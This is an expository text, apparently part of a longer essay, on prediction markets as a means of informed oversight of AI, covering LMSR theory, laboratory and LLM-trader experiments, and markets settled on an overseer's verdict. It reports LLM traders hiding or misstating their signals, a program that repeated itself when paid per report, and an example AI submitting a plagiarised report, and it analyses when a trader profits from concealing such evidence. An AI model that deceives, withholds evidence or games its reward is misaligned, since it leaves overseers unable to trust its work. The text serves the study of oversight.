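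The definition covers every possible P because trading changes what an outsider would believe. A market that opens with a 51% coin could in principle lead her to a belief at which no trader has a reason to move the price.

The theorem assumes an unlimited number of trades and puts no limit on how long the price takes to become accurate. Ostrovsky also left open whether an equilibrium always exists when later trades pay as much as earlier ones. In *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition*, Galanis and Mikhalishchev (2024) add that a small change in what the traders know can make a separable contract non-separable. They also find that if traders can buy further signals during the market, and those signals are cheap enough, the price becomes accurate for nearly every contract.

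### Why a trader may wait

The traders' total payment depends only on the first and last prices. If the last price will reflect everything they know anyway, their expected total is fixed, and Alice gains only what Bob loses. Suppose Alice trades first, then Bob, then Alice again. Bob has only one turn, so he does best by being honest. Alice has to decide whether to reveal her signal before or after Bob's turn, and she wants to leave him as little as possible.

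Her choice depends on how the signals relate to each other. The next table gives the expected payment for each signal when b = 100 and the market opens at the correct initial probability.

| What Alice and Bob know | Payment for the first signal revealed | Payment for the second |
|---|---|---|
| Both know the same decisive fact | 69.3 | 0 |
| Each has run an independent check that is 80% accurate | 19.3 | 12.6 |
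| Each has seen one coin, and the contract pays if both are heads | 21.6 | 34.7 |
| Each has seen one coin, and the contract pays if they differ | 0 | 69.3 |

With the two checks, Alice should reveal her result immediately. She then earns 19.3 and Bob earns 12.6, because the price already reflects part of the information from his check. If she waits, Bob earns the 19.3 instead.

Alice should wait to trade the contract that pays on two heads. The market opens at 0.25. The first trader moves the price to 0 after seeing tails or to 0.5 after seeing heads, and earns 21.6 on average. The second trader earns nothing if the price is 0. If it is 0.5, the second trader's coin determines whether the contract pays, and trading on it earns 69.3. The price is 0.5 half the time, so going second earns 34.7 on average. Alice can get this larger amount by not trading on her first turn, even though the contract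 is separable and the price will eventually be correct.

Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, turned this contrast into a general theory. Let V(A) be the score that someone who knows A can expect, and let V(A, B) be the score for someone who knows B as well. Signals are substitutes if B adds less for a person who already knows more:

$$V(A,B)-V(A) \;\le\; V(A',B)-V(A'),$$

where A′ is some part of the information in A, possibly none of it. If the inequality runs the other way, the signals are complements. Their everyday example is a commuter who wonders whether to take an umbrella. A barometer reading and a look at the clouds are substitutes, because either one makes the other less useful. Temperature and dew point tend to be complements, since rain depends largely on how close together they are.

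Chen and Waggoner proved that when signals are substitutes in a strict, strong sense, traders reveal them as early as possible in every equilibrium. When signals are complements in the same sense, traders hold them back as long as possible. The strong sense requires the inequality to hold even for partial or blurred versions of a signal, because a trader can choose to reveal only some of what she knows. Many real signals would be neither strong substitutes nor strong complements. In one of their examples, two traders know the same fact, and each also has half of a puzzle that neither can solve alone. The copies of the fact are substitutes, and the halves of the puzzle are complements.

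Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues (2010), in *Gaming Prediction Markets*, had already found two cases for the LMSR. In the first, the truth is fixed before trading, and the traders' signals depend on it but are otherwise independent of each other. For example, a product might break in its first month with probability 0.01 if its batch was made from good materials and 0.1 if it was made from poor ones, and each buyer knows only whether her own product broke. Honest trading is then the only equilibrium. In the second case, the signals are independent of each other and jointly produce the outcome, as votes do in an election, and honest trading is not an equilibrium. If such a market has no last round, and every signal matters whatever the others are, no equilibrium reveals all the traders' information in a finite number of trades.

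By this test, a market on whether an AI copied a novel looks fairly safe, because the copying has already happened and different inspectors will find different traces of it. A market on whether two pieces of software are dangerous together is more worrying if each inspector has seen only one of them.

### Bluffing

A trader can also mislead the others, as Conitzer shows with the uneven coin. Suppose Alice sees tails and trades the contract that pays if the coins differ. If she traded honestly, she would raise the price to 0.51. Instead she lowers it to 0.49, which costs her 0.06 on average. Bob concludes that she saw heads. If he saw heads himself, he thinks the coins match and pushes the price down to, say, 0.01. Alice now knows that they differ, and she buys until the price reaches 0.99. She gains 459.5 on that trade, and Bob loses 389.2.

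The bluff works only if Bob believes her first trade is honest. If he knew that she always bluffed, he would infer the opposite of what her trades suggested. Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues note that bluffing can therefore be part of an equilibrium only if the trader randomises, so that others cannot tell which of her trades are honest. Her trades then carry less information than an honest trader's would.

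A trader always does best by being honest on her last turn, so one remedy is to give each trader only one turn. But then early traders cannot respond to later ones, and the two-coin market still fails. Another remedy is to make traders myopic, which is hard with people, but one of the AI proposals requires it in training. Chen and colleagues propose a third, the discounted LMSR, which shrinks the payment for a trade by a constant factor with each turn. They proved that the gap between the price and the fully informed price then closes exponentially fast in every equilibrium. The discount may need to be steep. In the market that pays on two heads, Alice prefers revealing her coin at once to staying silent until her second turn only if each turn cuts payments by more than about 21%.

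Chen and Waggoner report that a sponsor mostly cannot turn complements into substitutes by choosing a different scoring rule. Conitzer suggests asking traders for their evidence instead of a probability, and having the mechanism work out what the evidence implies. That would solve the two-coin problem, but it would require a shared starting probability for everything that anyone might report. The mechanism would also have to accept free-form statements, such as a remark about the mood of a candidate's staff, which Conitzer found hard to imagine. Language models have made it much easier to handle such statements, but not to establish the shared starting probabilities.

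### Why anyone trades at all

Hanson's point that sensible people would turn down each other's bets has a formal version, the no-trade theorem, which the economists Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey published in 1982. As Chen and colleagues state it, rational, risk-neutral people who share initial beliefs and whose gains and losses add up to zero will not trade with each other, however different their private information.

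The two plagiarism checks show why. Alice's check was suspicious, so she puts the probability of plagiarism at 0.8 and offers Bob 60 cents for a share that pays 1 dollar if the novel is plagiarised. Bob's check was clean, so on his own evidence he puts the probability at 0.2. He infers from her offer that her check was suspicious, which raises his estimate to 0.5, but he would still gladly sell for 60 cents. Alice can foresee that Bob will accept only if his check was clean, because otherwise he would value the share at 94 cents and refuse. She would then be paying 60 cents for something worth 50, so she withdraws the offer. Offering 94 cents would get her a share whatever Bob had found, but she estimates that it is worth only 80.

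In the standard model, stock markets avoid this problem because some people trade for reasons other than information, and informed traders profit at their expense. A market made up entirely of AI systems that maximise their winnings would have no participant in that role unless its designers supplied one.

The LMSR's market maker fills that role, since it loses money to informed traders on average. Its subsidy pays people to reveal what they know but doesn't change the order in which they want to reveal it.

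### Experiments with people

In 1988 the economists Charles Plott and Shyam Sunder published the classic laboratory test. Groups of traders bought and sold an asset whose payout depended on which of three states the experimenters had drawn. In one version, the possible payouts were 50, 240 and 490 in laboratory money. When the payout was 50, the experimenters told half the traders that it was not 240 and the other half that it was not 490, so no trader knew the payout but the two clues together identified it.

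If the three values are equally likely and traders rely only on what they were told, those who have ruled out 240 value the asset at 270 and those who have ruled out 490 value it at 145. The price then settles near 270. But traders who think about each other's behaviour can work out the actual value. Anyone who had ruled out 50 would pay up to 365. Since nobody is bidding that much, nobody has ruled out 50, and the value must be 50.

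Plott and Sunder found that prices came close to the value implied by the traders' combined information when each possible state had its own contract, or when a single asset paid every trader the same. Prices did not come close when a single asset paid different traders different amounts. Plott and Sunder concluded that markets can pool information under some conditions, but later writers often cited them as showing that markets do so in general.

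In *Reconsidering Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information*, Corgnet, Deck and colleagues (2020) repeated the two successful designs with four times as much data, from 144 people, and did not replicate the result. On average, prices were closer to what traders would pay on their private information alone than to the pooled value. They calculated that someone who started with even odds on the theory would have been 95% confident in it after the original experiment and 0.2% confident after the replication, assuming that the effect, if real, was as large as the original suggested.

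They then combined the two features, using a separate contract for each state and giving every trader the same payout. Prices were now closer to the pooled value in all eight sessions. They missed it by about 48 units on average, compared with 127 for the price that private information alone would predict. This is encouraging for prediction markets, since most of them have both features, as does the LMSR. But the experiments used auctions without a market maker, and the pooled signals always identified the state with certainty. The published version, *When Do Security Markets Aggregate Dispersed Information?* (2022), calls the pooling of information fragile. In *Intermediaries and Information Aggregation in Fragmented Markets*, Choo, Kaplan and Zhou (2025) found that pooling can still occur even when differently informed people trade in two separate markets, with go-betweens active in both.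 Traders needed more experience when fewer go-betweens competed.

Page and Siemroth's *How much information is incorporated in financial asset prices?* (2021) used data from 664 experimental markets in five studies and found that prices reflected almost all the public information but less than half of the traders' private information. These results are probably a better guide to an ordinary market than the best results of Corgnet and colleagues, because they draw on several experiments rather than one favourable design. They are discouraging for an overseer, who wants the private information and can get the public information without a market.

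People may not reason as far as the theory requires. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) cites experiments in which most people managed no more than two steps of thinking about what others think, and it found a similar limit when language models traded. The theory also assumes that traders can attach exact probabilities to everything. Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2019) showed, in theory and in the laboratory, that separable contracts can fail when traders have only vague beliefs and dislike vagueness. The opening price then influences the final price, even though an uninformed market maker chose it.

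Even large financial markets seem to have this problem. *How well do financial prices aggregate dispersed information?* (Bond, 2025) estimates that a single representative investor knows much more than the price conveys.

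## Experiments with AI traders

With language models as traders, economists can rerun these laboratory tests cheaply and control exactly what information each trader has. Galanis did this with an LMSR market at b = 100. Three language models traded on whether a company's quarterly profits would exceed 1 million. The answer depended on three yes-or-no signals, such as whether sales in one country would pass a target, and each signal had an even chance of being yes. The traders were given the rule connecting the signals to the answer, and their combined information was always enough to work out the answer.

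The traders each started with £1,000. They traded in a fixed order for three, six or nine rounds, so each had one, two or three turns. The prompt for each turn listed the past trades and showed how far purchases of various sizes would move the price, so the models did not have to do the LMSR arithmetic.

The experiment had four versions of increasing difficulty. In the first three, each trader saw one signal. In the fourth and hardest, each trader saw the other two traders' signals but not its own. The table gives the prices three myopic traders would set if they reasoned perfectly, followed by what happened.

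| Version | The contract pays if | Actual signals | Ideal price after each trade | Median probability on the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | at least two signals are yes | yes, yes, yes | 0.75, 1, 1 | nearly 1 |
| Medium | all three are yes | yes, yes, no | 0.25, 0.5, 0 | nearly 1 |
| Hard | all three are yes | yes, yes, yes | 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 0.73 |
| Very hard | exactly two are yes | yes, yes, yes | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |

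All four contracts are separable, so Ostrovsky's theorem predicts that the price will end up right in every version, given enough rounds.

The very hard version adapts a well-known puzzle about three girls who can see each other's hats but not their own. The first trader sees two yeses. The contract pays if the trader's own signal is no and is worthless if it is yes, so the trader sets the price at 0.5. The others can infer that the first trader did not see two noes, because it would then have set the price at 0. The second trader also sees two yeses and leaves the price at 0.5.

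The third trader has to infer its own signal from the second trader's decision not to trade. If the third trader's signal were no, the second trader would have seen it and known from the first trade that its own signal must be yes. The second trader would then have counted exactly two yeses and raised the price to 1. Because the second trader left the price alone, the third trader can conclude that its own signal is yes and the right price is 0.

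### What the January markets showed

Galanis ran 1,772 markets in January 2026 with eight models: Claude Haiku 3.5 and 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-5 mini, and two small models that ran locally, gemma3:4b and qwen3:8b. Eight of the twelve teams had three copies of one model, and the other four combined different models.

The medians are weak evidence of a steady decline from success to failure, because the medium version hardly tests pooling. The trader who moves last in that version sees a no, and so knows that the contract is worthless whatever the others have done. Even so, 15.2% of these markets ended within 0.1 of the wrong answer, probably because weaker models made simple mistakes.

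The result in the hard version may also overstate the weaker models' ability. Their prices drifted to about 0.75 in both versions, although the right price was 1 in the hard version and 0 in the very hard one. Each version always used the same signals, so a team that tended to buy would look well informed in the hard version.

The traders lost an average of £46 each per market, though pooling their information perfectly would have earned them about £25 each. The market maker, which is supposed to pay for information, therefore gained about £138 per market. Only Gemini 3 Flash made a profit. Teams that scored higher on a general index of model ability had fewer very inaccurate markets, but their median market was no more accurate.

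Galanis also tested three changes, none of which made a detectable difference to accuracy: letting the traders post public comments, running the market for longer, and telling traders to maximise their profit over the whole market instead of the current round. The theory predicts all three results, because it implies that the price will become accurate without these changes. But prices in the harder versions were often wrong, so there was room for improvement, and the theory doesn't explain why none appeared.

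Some of these null results are stronger evidence than others. Galanis calculates that the experiment could reliably have detected fairly modest effects of comments or market length on the average error. The test of strategic instructions was informative in the very hard version, but in the hard version it could have missed an effect even if the instructions had completely fixed the problem.

Markets opened at 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. The opening price had no detectable effect on average, although the test was weak. In the very hard version, the worst markets did even worse when they opened closer to the truth. This may be because the right price there was always 0. If a market opens at 0.3, the first trader has to buy to reach 0.5, and a careless trader could mistake this purchase for good news and push the price higher.

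Galanis then ran 1,728 more markets with a prompt that summarised the first wave's findings, such as which turn in the trading order was most profitable, but accuracy did not improve.

### What the traders kept to themselves

At each turn, a trader wrote a private note that only it could read later and, in half the conditions, a public comment. The private notes averaged 83.5 words and the public comments 40. Galanis calls this gap information hoarding, but the lengths alone are weak evidence of hoarding because the private note also had to justify the trade.

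A better measure came from having Gemini 3 Flash judge whether each comment revealed the trader's signal, withheld it or misstated it. Traders were most secretive in the first round and became more open in rounds 3, 6 and 9. Those are the three possible lengths of a market, so at first sight the traders were waiting until honesty could no longer cost them anything. But they also opened up in round 6 of nine-round markets, when the trader whose turn it was still had another to come. The first two traders didn't become noticeably more open on their own last turns, when they had nothing left to protect. Galanis concludes that the models were probably responding to round numbers and not planning ahead. (Rounds 3, 6 and 9 always belonged to the third trader, so something about that position could also be responsible.)

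In the second wave, where the prompt mentioned that comments had no effect on accuracy, the traders became more secretive and deceptive.

This secrecy would be a serious drawback for an overseer. In the very hard version, the first trader could have told the other two the answer in one honest comment. But the traders were instructed to maximise their own profit, so they had a reason to keep quiet.

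### Stronger models

In April 2026 Galanis ran another 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released stronger models. The table shows the share of markets that ended within 0.1 of the right price.

| Version | Four strongest January teams | April teams |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 66.0% | 80.6% |
| Medium | 86.8% | 100% |
| Hard | 43.8% | 51.4% |
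| Very hard | 22.2% | 16.7% |

The improvement in the easy and hard versions is evidence that the traders pooled information. A trader relying only on its own signal would have stopped at 0.75 in the easy version and 0.25 in the hard one, so teams that got close to 1 must usually have learned from each other's trades or comments.

In the very hard version, 30.3% of all January markets ended within 0.1 of the wrong answer, compared with 10.4% of the April markets. But the share that ended within 0.1 of 0.5 rose from 37.6% to 66.0%. Galanis describes this as hedging. The same thing would happen if every trader used its own two signals correctly and learned nothing from the others, since those two signals alone imply a price of exactly 0.5. The stronger models made fewer blunders, but they were no better at interpreting another trader's inaction. When asked separately, the January models could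 describe the hat puzzle fairly accurately, yet none seems to have recognised it in the market.

### Ten traders and a distant settlement

In Galanis's markets, the combined signals fully determined the answer. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) tested the more common case in which everyone has noisy evidence about a probability. Ten copies of GPT-5.2 traded on an event whose true probability was either 0.05 or 0.95. Each saw the results of its own 200 random draws at that probability. They traded with each other for ten rounds in an auction without a market maker. Maresca ran 400 of these sessions.

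Maresca tested how traders behave when settlement is far away. Money in a prediction market normally earns no interest, so a trader who expects to gain a few cents in two years may prefer to buy bonds. When the event was four days away, the traders ended with 74.9% of their wealth in the market. When it was two years away and they could earn a safe 8% elsewhere, the share fell to 16.9%. Paying interest on their market holdings raised the share to 61.6%.

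The longer wait reduced price accuracy much less than it reduced participation. The final price differed from the true probability by an average of 0.020 in the four-day markets and 0.028 in the two-year markets, and paying interest removed most of the increase. Maresca's extension of an existing economic model had predicted that the longer wait would add about 0.06 to the error.

The market's average error was 0.020, making it less accurate than any one of its traders could have been alone. The share of successes in a single trader's 200 draws would miss the true probability by only about 0.012 on average, and pooling all 2,000 draws would reduce this to about 0.004. The market's error also grew as trading went on. In the four-day markets, the final price was 0.016 away from the traders' average estimate, so much of the error came from how their estimates were turned into a price. Prices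 near 0 and 1 are unreliable in human markets too, and Maresca deliberately chose extreme probabilities, so the market might be more accurate for events with probabilities nearer 0.5.

### Judging one's own chances

The traders in both experiments could work out how reliable their signals were. An AI that inspects software has to judge for itself how reliable its inspection is, and under the LMSR this judgment determines how far it should move the price.

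In *MarketBench*, Fradkin and Krishnan (2026) showed six models 93 programming tasks from real software projects and asked each model for the probability that it could complete each task in one attempt. They compared the answers with the results of actual runs.

| Model | Average stated chance | Actual success rate | Improvement on always stating the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | +6.0% |
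| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 77.4% | +1.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 80.6% | −11.1% |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% | 79.6% | −11.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | −19.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% | −30.5% |

The last column compares each model's Brier penalty with that of a forecaster who knows the model's overall success rate and states it for every task. Only the two Claude models did better than this forecaster, and only slightly.

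The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the models weren't given their success rates in advance. The question about "one attempt" also didn't make clear that the successful runs took place in a well-equipped programming environment where a model could run tests and revise its work. Fradkin and Krishnan addressed the first problem by adding a summary of the model's record on other tasks to the prompt. The average penalty fell from 0.184 to 0.169, but stating the success rate every time would have given a penalty of only 0.165. So the models' predictions, taken together, seem to have contained almost no information about which particular tasks the models would fail.

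In a simulated auction for the same tasks, with bids calculated from the models' forecasts, the overconfident Gemini model won 84.6% of the time and GPT-5.2 won 5.4%. Adding the summaries changed which models won but did not raise average profits. An overseer who relied on such bids would tend to favor the most confident model, which may not be the best informed.

### Markets of trained agents

An artificial prediction market uses much simpler traders. Each is a small program with some money and a betting rule. A training process adjusts the whole population until the market's prices are accurate on past cases. The traders respond to the price, but they don't infer what information other traders have.

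One group of researchers has used markets with AI traders to predict whether published findings in the social sciences will replicate, meaning that repeating the study with new data will give a similar result. Each agent represents a past study with a known result. If that study replicated, the agent buys only shares that pay when a new study replicates; otherwise it buys only the opposite shares. The agent compares each new paper with its own study on 41 features, such as statistics, authors and journal, and buys a share if the two are similar enough to justify the price. The LMSR sets the prices. After each round of training, the program deletes unprofitable agents and makes altered copies of the most profitable ones.

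Chakravorti, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial prediction markets present a novel opportunity for human-AI collaboration*, trained and tested this kind of market on 192 findings. Its best version was right on 79% of the test papers it answered, but it answered only 36% of them, because no agent found the others similar enough to bet on. That version was also the best of 441 settings the researchers tried, so the 79% probably overstates how well the market would do on new papers. An earlier version had reached 89.4% on about a third of its test papers. Markets of human researchers correctly predicted the result for 73% of 104 studies, with no studies left out, according to *Replication Markets* (2020).

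When agents don't trade on an unfamiliar paper, users know not to rely on its price. But this also leaves the market very thin, with only a few dozen of the 1,080 agents trading on a typical paper. When Chakravorti and colleagues added about one agent per thousand that always bought the wrong shares, the best market's F1 score, a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.84 to 0.34. Adding the same number of agents that always bought the right shares raised it to 0.93.

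*Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026) describes the next step, live markets in which people traded alongside the agents. The team ran them in April 2023 on 30 studies whose replication results were not yet public, after training the agents on 402 earlier replications. Ninety-seven researchers took part, each with $25 to invest per market, while each agent had $500. Each market ran for 12 hours, and both people and agents could trade only one share at a time.

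The researchers conclude that the mixed markets matched or outperformed the agents alone in most fields, and by their measure the mixed markets had lower error in four of the six fields. However, the mixed markets predicted only 16 of the 30 replication outcomes correctly, while the agents alone predicted 17. The agents alone priced every study between 0.61 and 0.76, which amounts to predicting that all 30 would replicate, and 17 did. In the three fields that also had human-only markets, the humans predicted 9 of 15 outcomes correctly, the agents 8 and the mixed markets 7.

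Error in these results is the average distance between the price and the outcome, a form of the linear score, which rewards exaggeration. Answering "certain to replicate" every time would have given an average error of 0.43, lower than the agents' 0.47 or the mixed markets' 0.45. Under the Brier score, the average penalty was 0.249 for the agents and 0.246 for the mixed markets, while answering 0.5 every time would have given 0.250. With only 30 studies, these results can't show that prices in either kind of market contained any information about which findings would replicate.

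### Later experiments in 2026

*Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026) separates two reasons why language models may disagree. Copies of one model may have read different documents, or different models may draw different conclusions from the same document. Most of Galanis's teams were copies of one model with different documents. The theory of pooling applies most directly to such teams because it assumes that traders start with the same beliefs. Without different documents, copies may add little to a team. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that ten small Llama 3.1 traders in an LMSR market tended to fail together on hard questions.

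Real markets are a harder test than laboratory ones. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (August 2026) cites PolyBench, a benchmark that reports simulated losses from trading on snapshots of past markets.

*The Market Is the Reward* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, November 2026) reports a simulation in which settlement could go wrong. A sponsor divided a fixed budget between gathering evidence, providing liquidity and reviewing settlements for up to 60 contracts on the release of datasets. Perfecting liquidity first improved the market's overall score by 0.37, while perfecting information first improved it by only 0.09, because evidence is of little use if nobody can afford to trade on it.

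When the sponsor paid the evidence-gathering program per report, the program repeated itself, and the number of contracts settled wrongly rose from 0.80 to 2.22 per run. In six further runs, Claude models read the news and traded for clients. The stronger model earned clearly more for its clients than the weaker one when the sponsor paid only for new evidence, but not when it paid per report. Most of the runs used simple programmed traders, so they are better evidence about how to design a market than about how language models behave in one.

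The evidence that AI traders can pool information is therefore modest so far. The stronger language models usually get the price right when one trader knows the answer or when a trade plainly reveals the trader's signal. They fail when they have to infer information from what another trader didn't do, and Maresca's traders lost accuracy even with strong evidence and a simple question. Newer models may well do better, since the April models already did better in the easier versions.

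None of these experiments tested whether a trader can predict a judge. Galanis and Maresca fixed the right answer before trading began, and the programming tasks had automatic tests. The replication markets came closest, because traders bet on the result of a single replication, which can be wrong about the finding. But their trades and arguments had no influence on that result.

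## Betting on what the overseer will conclude

Suppose a contract pays 1 if the overseer's verdict on a piece of work is "plagiarised" and nothing if the verdict is "original". The shares, prices and scoring rule work as before, but whoever runs the market settles the contract by looking up the overseer's verdict, and nobody checks whether the work was copied.

Let a be the probability that the work is copied, given everything the traders know. Let h be the chance that the overseer calls it plagiarised if it is copied, and f the chance that she calls it plagiarised if it is original. Traders who know these numbers will set the price at

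$$a h + (1-a) f \;=\; a + \bigl[(1-a) f - a(1-h)\bigr].$$

The first term on the right is the true probability. The bracketed expression is the judge's bias, which is the rate of false accusations minus the rate of missed copies.

The bias can be zero even when the overseer judges badly. Suppose an overseer misses 40% of copied works (h = 0.6) and wrongly judges 10% of original ones to be copied (f = 0.1). If one work in five is copied, the two kinds of error cancel and the price is 0.2, the true probability. But when traders learn that a particular work is copied, its price rises only to 0.6, and when they learn that it is original, its price falls only to 0.1.

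### Which verdict?

An overseer may change her mind as she reads further, so the contract has to specify which verdict counts.

The overseer's first impression is the easiest conclusion to settle a market on. The price then forecasts how the work will look to her at a glance. A trader earns money by knowing her tastes and gains nothing from knowing about a flaw she won't notice at a glance. This price is useful for predicting her reaction without bothering her, but useless for informed oversight.

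A contract can instead settle on her verdict after a fixed amount of study, such as a week with a search engine. How close this price comes to the truth depends on what the study can uncover, and also on whether she sees the traders' evidence. The effect is easiest to see if she ends her study by stating a probability R instead of a yes or no. The LMSR can pay a trader who moves the price from $r_{t-1}$ to $r_t$

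$$b\left[R\,\ln\frac{r_t}{r_{t-1}} + (1-R)\,\ln\frac{1-r_t}{1-r_{t-1}}\right],$$

and the trader does best by setting the price at the value of R that it expects.

Suppose again that a trader runs a check that is right 80% of the time, and a suspicious result raises the trader's estimate of copying from 0.5 to 0.8. The overseer will run one independent check of the same quality without seeing the trader's. She will report 0.8 if her result is suspicious and 0.2 if it isn't. The trader thinks her check has a 68% chance of coming back suspicious, so it sets the price at her expected report, 0.68 × 0.8 + 0.32 × 0.2 ≈ 0.61. The trader's evidence moves the price only from 0.5 to 0.61, rather than to 0.8, because the overseer will never see that evidence.

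Showing the overseer the trader's result brings the price back to 0.8. She will then report 0.94 if her own check agrees and 0.5 if it doesn't, for an expected report of 0.8. Letting her study for longer also moves the price toward 0.8. The trader expects her to report 0.70 on average after three independent checks of her own, and 0.78 after ten.

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, built a market on this effect that needs no outside judge. The market closes at random after some trade. The last trader has seen every earlier forecast, so the mechanism uses its forecast in place of the truth to score earlier traders. The last few traders receive a flat fee because they are too close to the end for scoring to keep them honest. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen proved that honest forecasting is an equilibrium if the traders share their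 initial beliefs and their signals are independent of each other given the truth. Traders who all ignore their signals and repeat the same forecast are also in equilibrium, but they earn nothing.

So in theory a well-informed judge can stand in for the truth, but the theorem assumes that this judge reasons perfectly, which rules out bias. It also requires the judge's evidence to be independent of everyone else's. If an overseer runs ten searches in an index that doesn't contain the stolen book, they give her no more evidence than one search would.

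The most ambitious contract settles on what the overseer would conclude after hearing every relevant argument. The training proposal *AI safety via market making* aims at something close to this. The price would then be a forecast of her considered opinion, and a hidden flaw would count if some argument could make her see it. Nobody can hear every argument, so any real procedure has to use an approximation. The bias also remains in another form, because a bad argument that would persuade her moves this price as much as a good one.

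### If nobody knows who will judge

A trader who knows the judge can bet on the judge's quirks. One suggested remedy is to keep the judge's identity secret or choose the judge only after trading ends.

*Deep Funding*, by Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta, discusses a scheme that divides grants among open-source software projects. Traders bet on the share of credit that a jury would give each project. If a project's true share is w and the jurors' expected bias is b, a perfectly informed trader pushes the price to w + b. Yeung and colleagues argue that traders with no information about the bias will trade until the price is w. A simple way to keep traders from learning about the bias, they say, is to hide the jurors' identities or not select the jurors in advance.

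The argument works for personal bias. Suppose a project deserves 20% of the credit, and half the possible jurors would give it 25% and the other half 15%. A trader who knows which juror will decide will price the project at 0.25 or 0.15, but one who knows only the pool will price it at 0.20, which is correct and therefore more accurate than any single juror's verdict.

Keeping the jury secret doesn't remove bias that the jurors share. If all of them overrate famous projects by five points, the price of this project is 0.25 whoever ends up on the jury. Secrecy replaces the bias of one juror with the average bias of the pool, and that average is zero only by luck or good selection. The organisers can't easily hide a shared bias either, since traders can learn it from past verdicts. Yeung and colleagues also suggest giving jurors summaries written by language models. This might well help, but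 any mistake that appears in all the summaries becomes a bias that all the jurors share.

Legal scholars and economists had a version of this dispute in 2008. The law professor Michael Abramowicz proposed "predictocracy", in which markets make government decisions by forecasting whether a later evaluator, picked at random from a pool, will approve of them. Hanson preferred his own system, futarchy, in which voters choose a measure of national welfare and markets forecast which policies would raise it. In *Futarchy vs. Predictocracy*, a reply to Abramowicz, Hanson objected that if the evaluators are legislators, the traders will be forecasting the decision of someone who panders to voters' illusions. He thought waiting for hindsight wouldn't help much, because voters misjudge past policies nearly as easily as future ones. A review of Abramowicz's book, *Predictocracy (part 1)* (2008), raised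 a similar doubt about interest groups. Abramowicz expected that delaying the evaluation would weaken their influence over evaluators, but the reviewer replied that in many cases the evaluator will effectively belong to the group.

The greatest risk for an overseer of AI systems is a bias that all the judges share. Choosing a judge at random doesn't help if, for example, none of them would recognise plagiarised passages.

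### The plagiarised report

*Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* gives the example of an AI that hands in a report copied from several obscure books, where the decisive evidence is the list of those books. Suppose an overseer working alone would detect the copying 5% of the time, but would call the report plagiarised 95% of the time if someone showed her the books. For simplicity, assume also that she never condemns an original report and that one report in ten is copied.

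Traders who know nothing about this report will price "judged plagiarised" at 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. A second AI system, which recognises the passages, then enters the market. The table shows where it should move the price, and what it can expect to earn if b = 100.

| What the trader knows and can do | Best price | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the report is original | 0 | 0.5 |
| Knows it is copied, but cannot show the overseer the books | 0.05 | 7.1 |
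| Knows it is copied, and can show the overseer the books | 0.95 | 483.5 |

In the middle row, the trader is certain of the plagiarism but still puts the probability of a plagiarism verdict at 0.05. This is the right forecast because the bet is on the overseer's verdict, and she will probably miss the plagiarism. Anyone who reads 0.05 as the probability that the report is copied will be badly misled.

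An overseer who knew her own error rates exactly could do better. She could work out from them that the price would reach 0.05 only if the traders were sure the report was copied. But if she also condemned 5% of original reports, the price would be 0.05 whether or not the report was copied, and she could deduce nothing from it. She is also unlikely to know how often she misses flaws of a kind she has never caught.

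In the last row, the trader earns almost 70 times as much by making the fact public. It should buy its shares before showing her the books, since other traders would raise the price as soon as they saw the evidence. In *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, Saunders saw a conflict of interest in an AI rewarded for explaining its own work. The trader avoids this conflict because it has bet on a lower opinion of the report.

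The example generalises. Let $v_0$ be the chance of a "plagiarised" verdict if the overseer never receives the hidden evidence, $v_1$ the chance if she does, and q the chance that it reaches her. A trader who holds the evidence should set the price at

$$(1-q)\,v_0 + q\,v_1 \;=\; v_0 + q\,(v_1 - v_0).$$

The evidence raises the price by the chance that it reaches the overseer multiplied by the difference it makes to her verdict when it does. If the trader has only an even chance of getting the books in front of the overseer, the price is 0.50. If either factor is zero, the price stays at $v_0$ and the trader has no reason to reveal the evidence.

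Evidence can fail this test for ordinary reasons. The rules may forbid new material after a deadline, the overseer may not have time to understand the evidence, or she may understand it and not care. The cat picture with a hidden message may also fail if no trader has the key.

The condition is necessary but not sufficient. A trader with the books can either buy "judged plagiarised" and reveal the books, or sell "judged plagiarised" and keep quiet. At a price of 0.005, revealing is far better. But suppose rumours of copying have already pushed the price to 0.70, because everyone expects somebody to produce the source. If this trader is the only one who has it, revealing it earns 20.1 on average and hiding it earns 96.3. With these detection rates, hiding it earns more whenever the price is above 0.5. A second trader with the same books would spoil this plan, so an overseer has good reason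 to want several traders who can find the same flaw.

Hanson noted in *Deliberation in Prediction Markets* that even a trader who means to reveal its evidence may delay in the hope of trading on it again. The overseer's verdict at least sets a deadline, since evidence that arrives after the verdict doesn't affect the payout.

### The case for betting on verdicts

Supporters of these markets argue that vague questions need a careful judge, who is slow and expensive. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, calls the solution distilled human judgment in *From prediction markets to info finance* (2024). A community starts with a procedure that its members trust but that is too slow or expensive to use often. For each decision, it opens a lightly subsidised market on what the procedure would conclude. The community acts on the price and runs the procedure only in rare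 cases. Traders make money only by correctly predicting the procedure's conclusion, so prices should come to imitate it over time.

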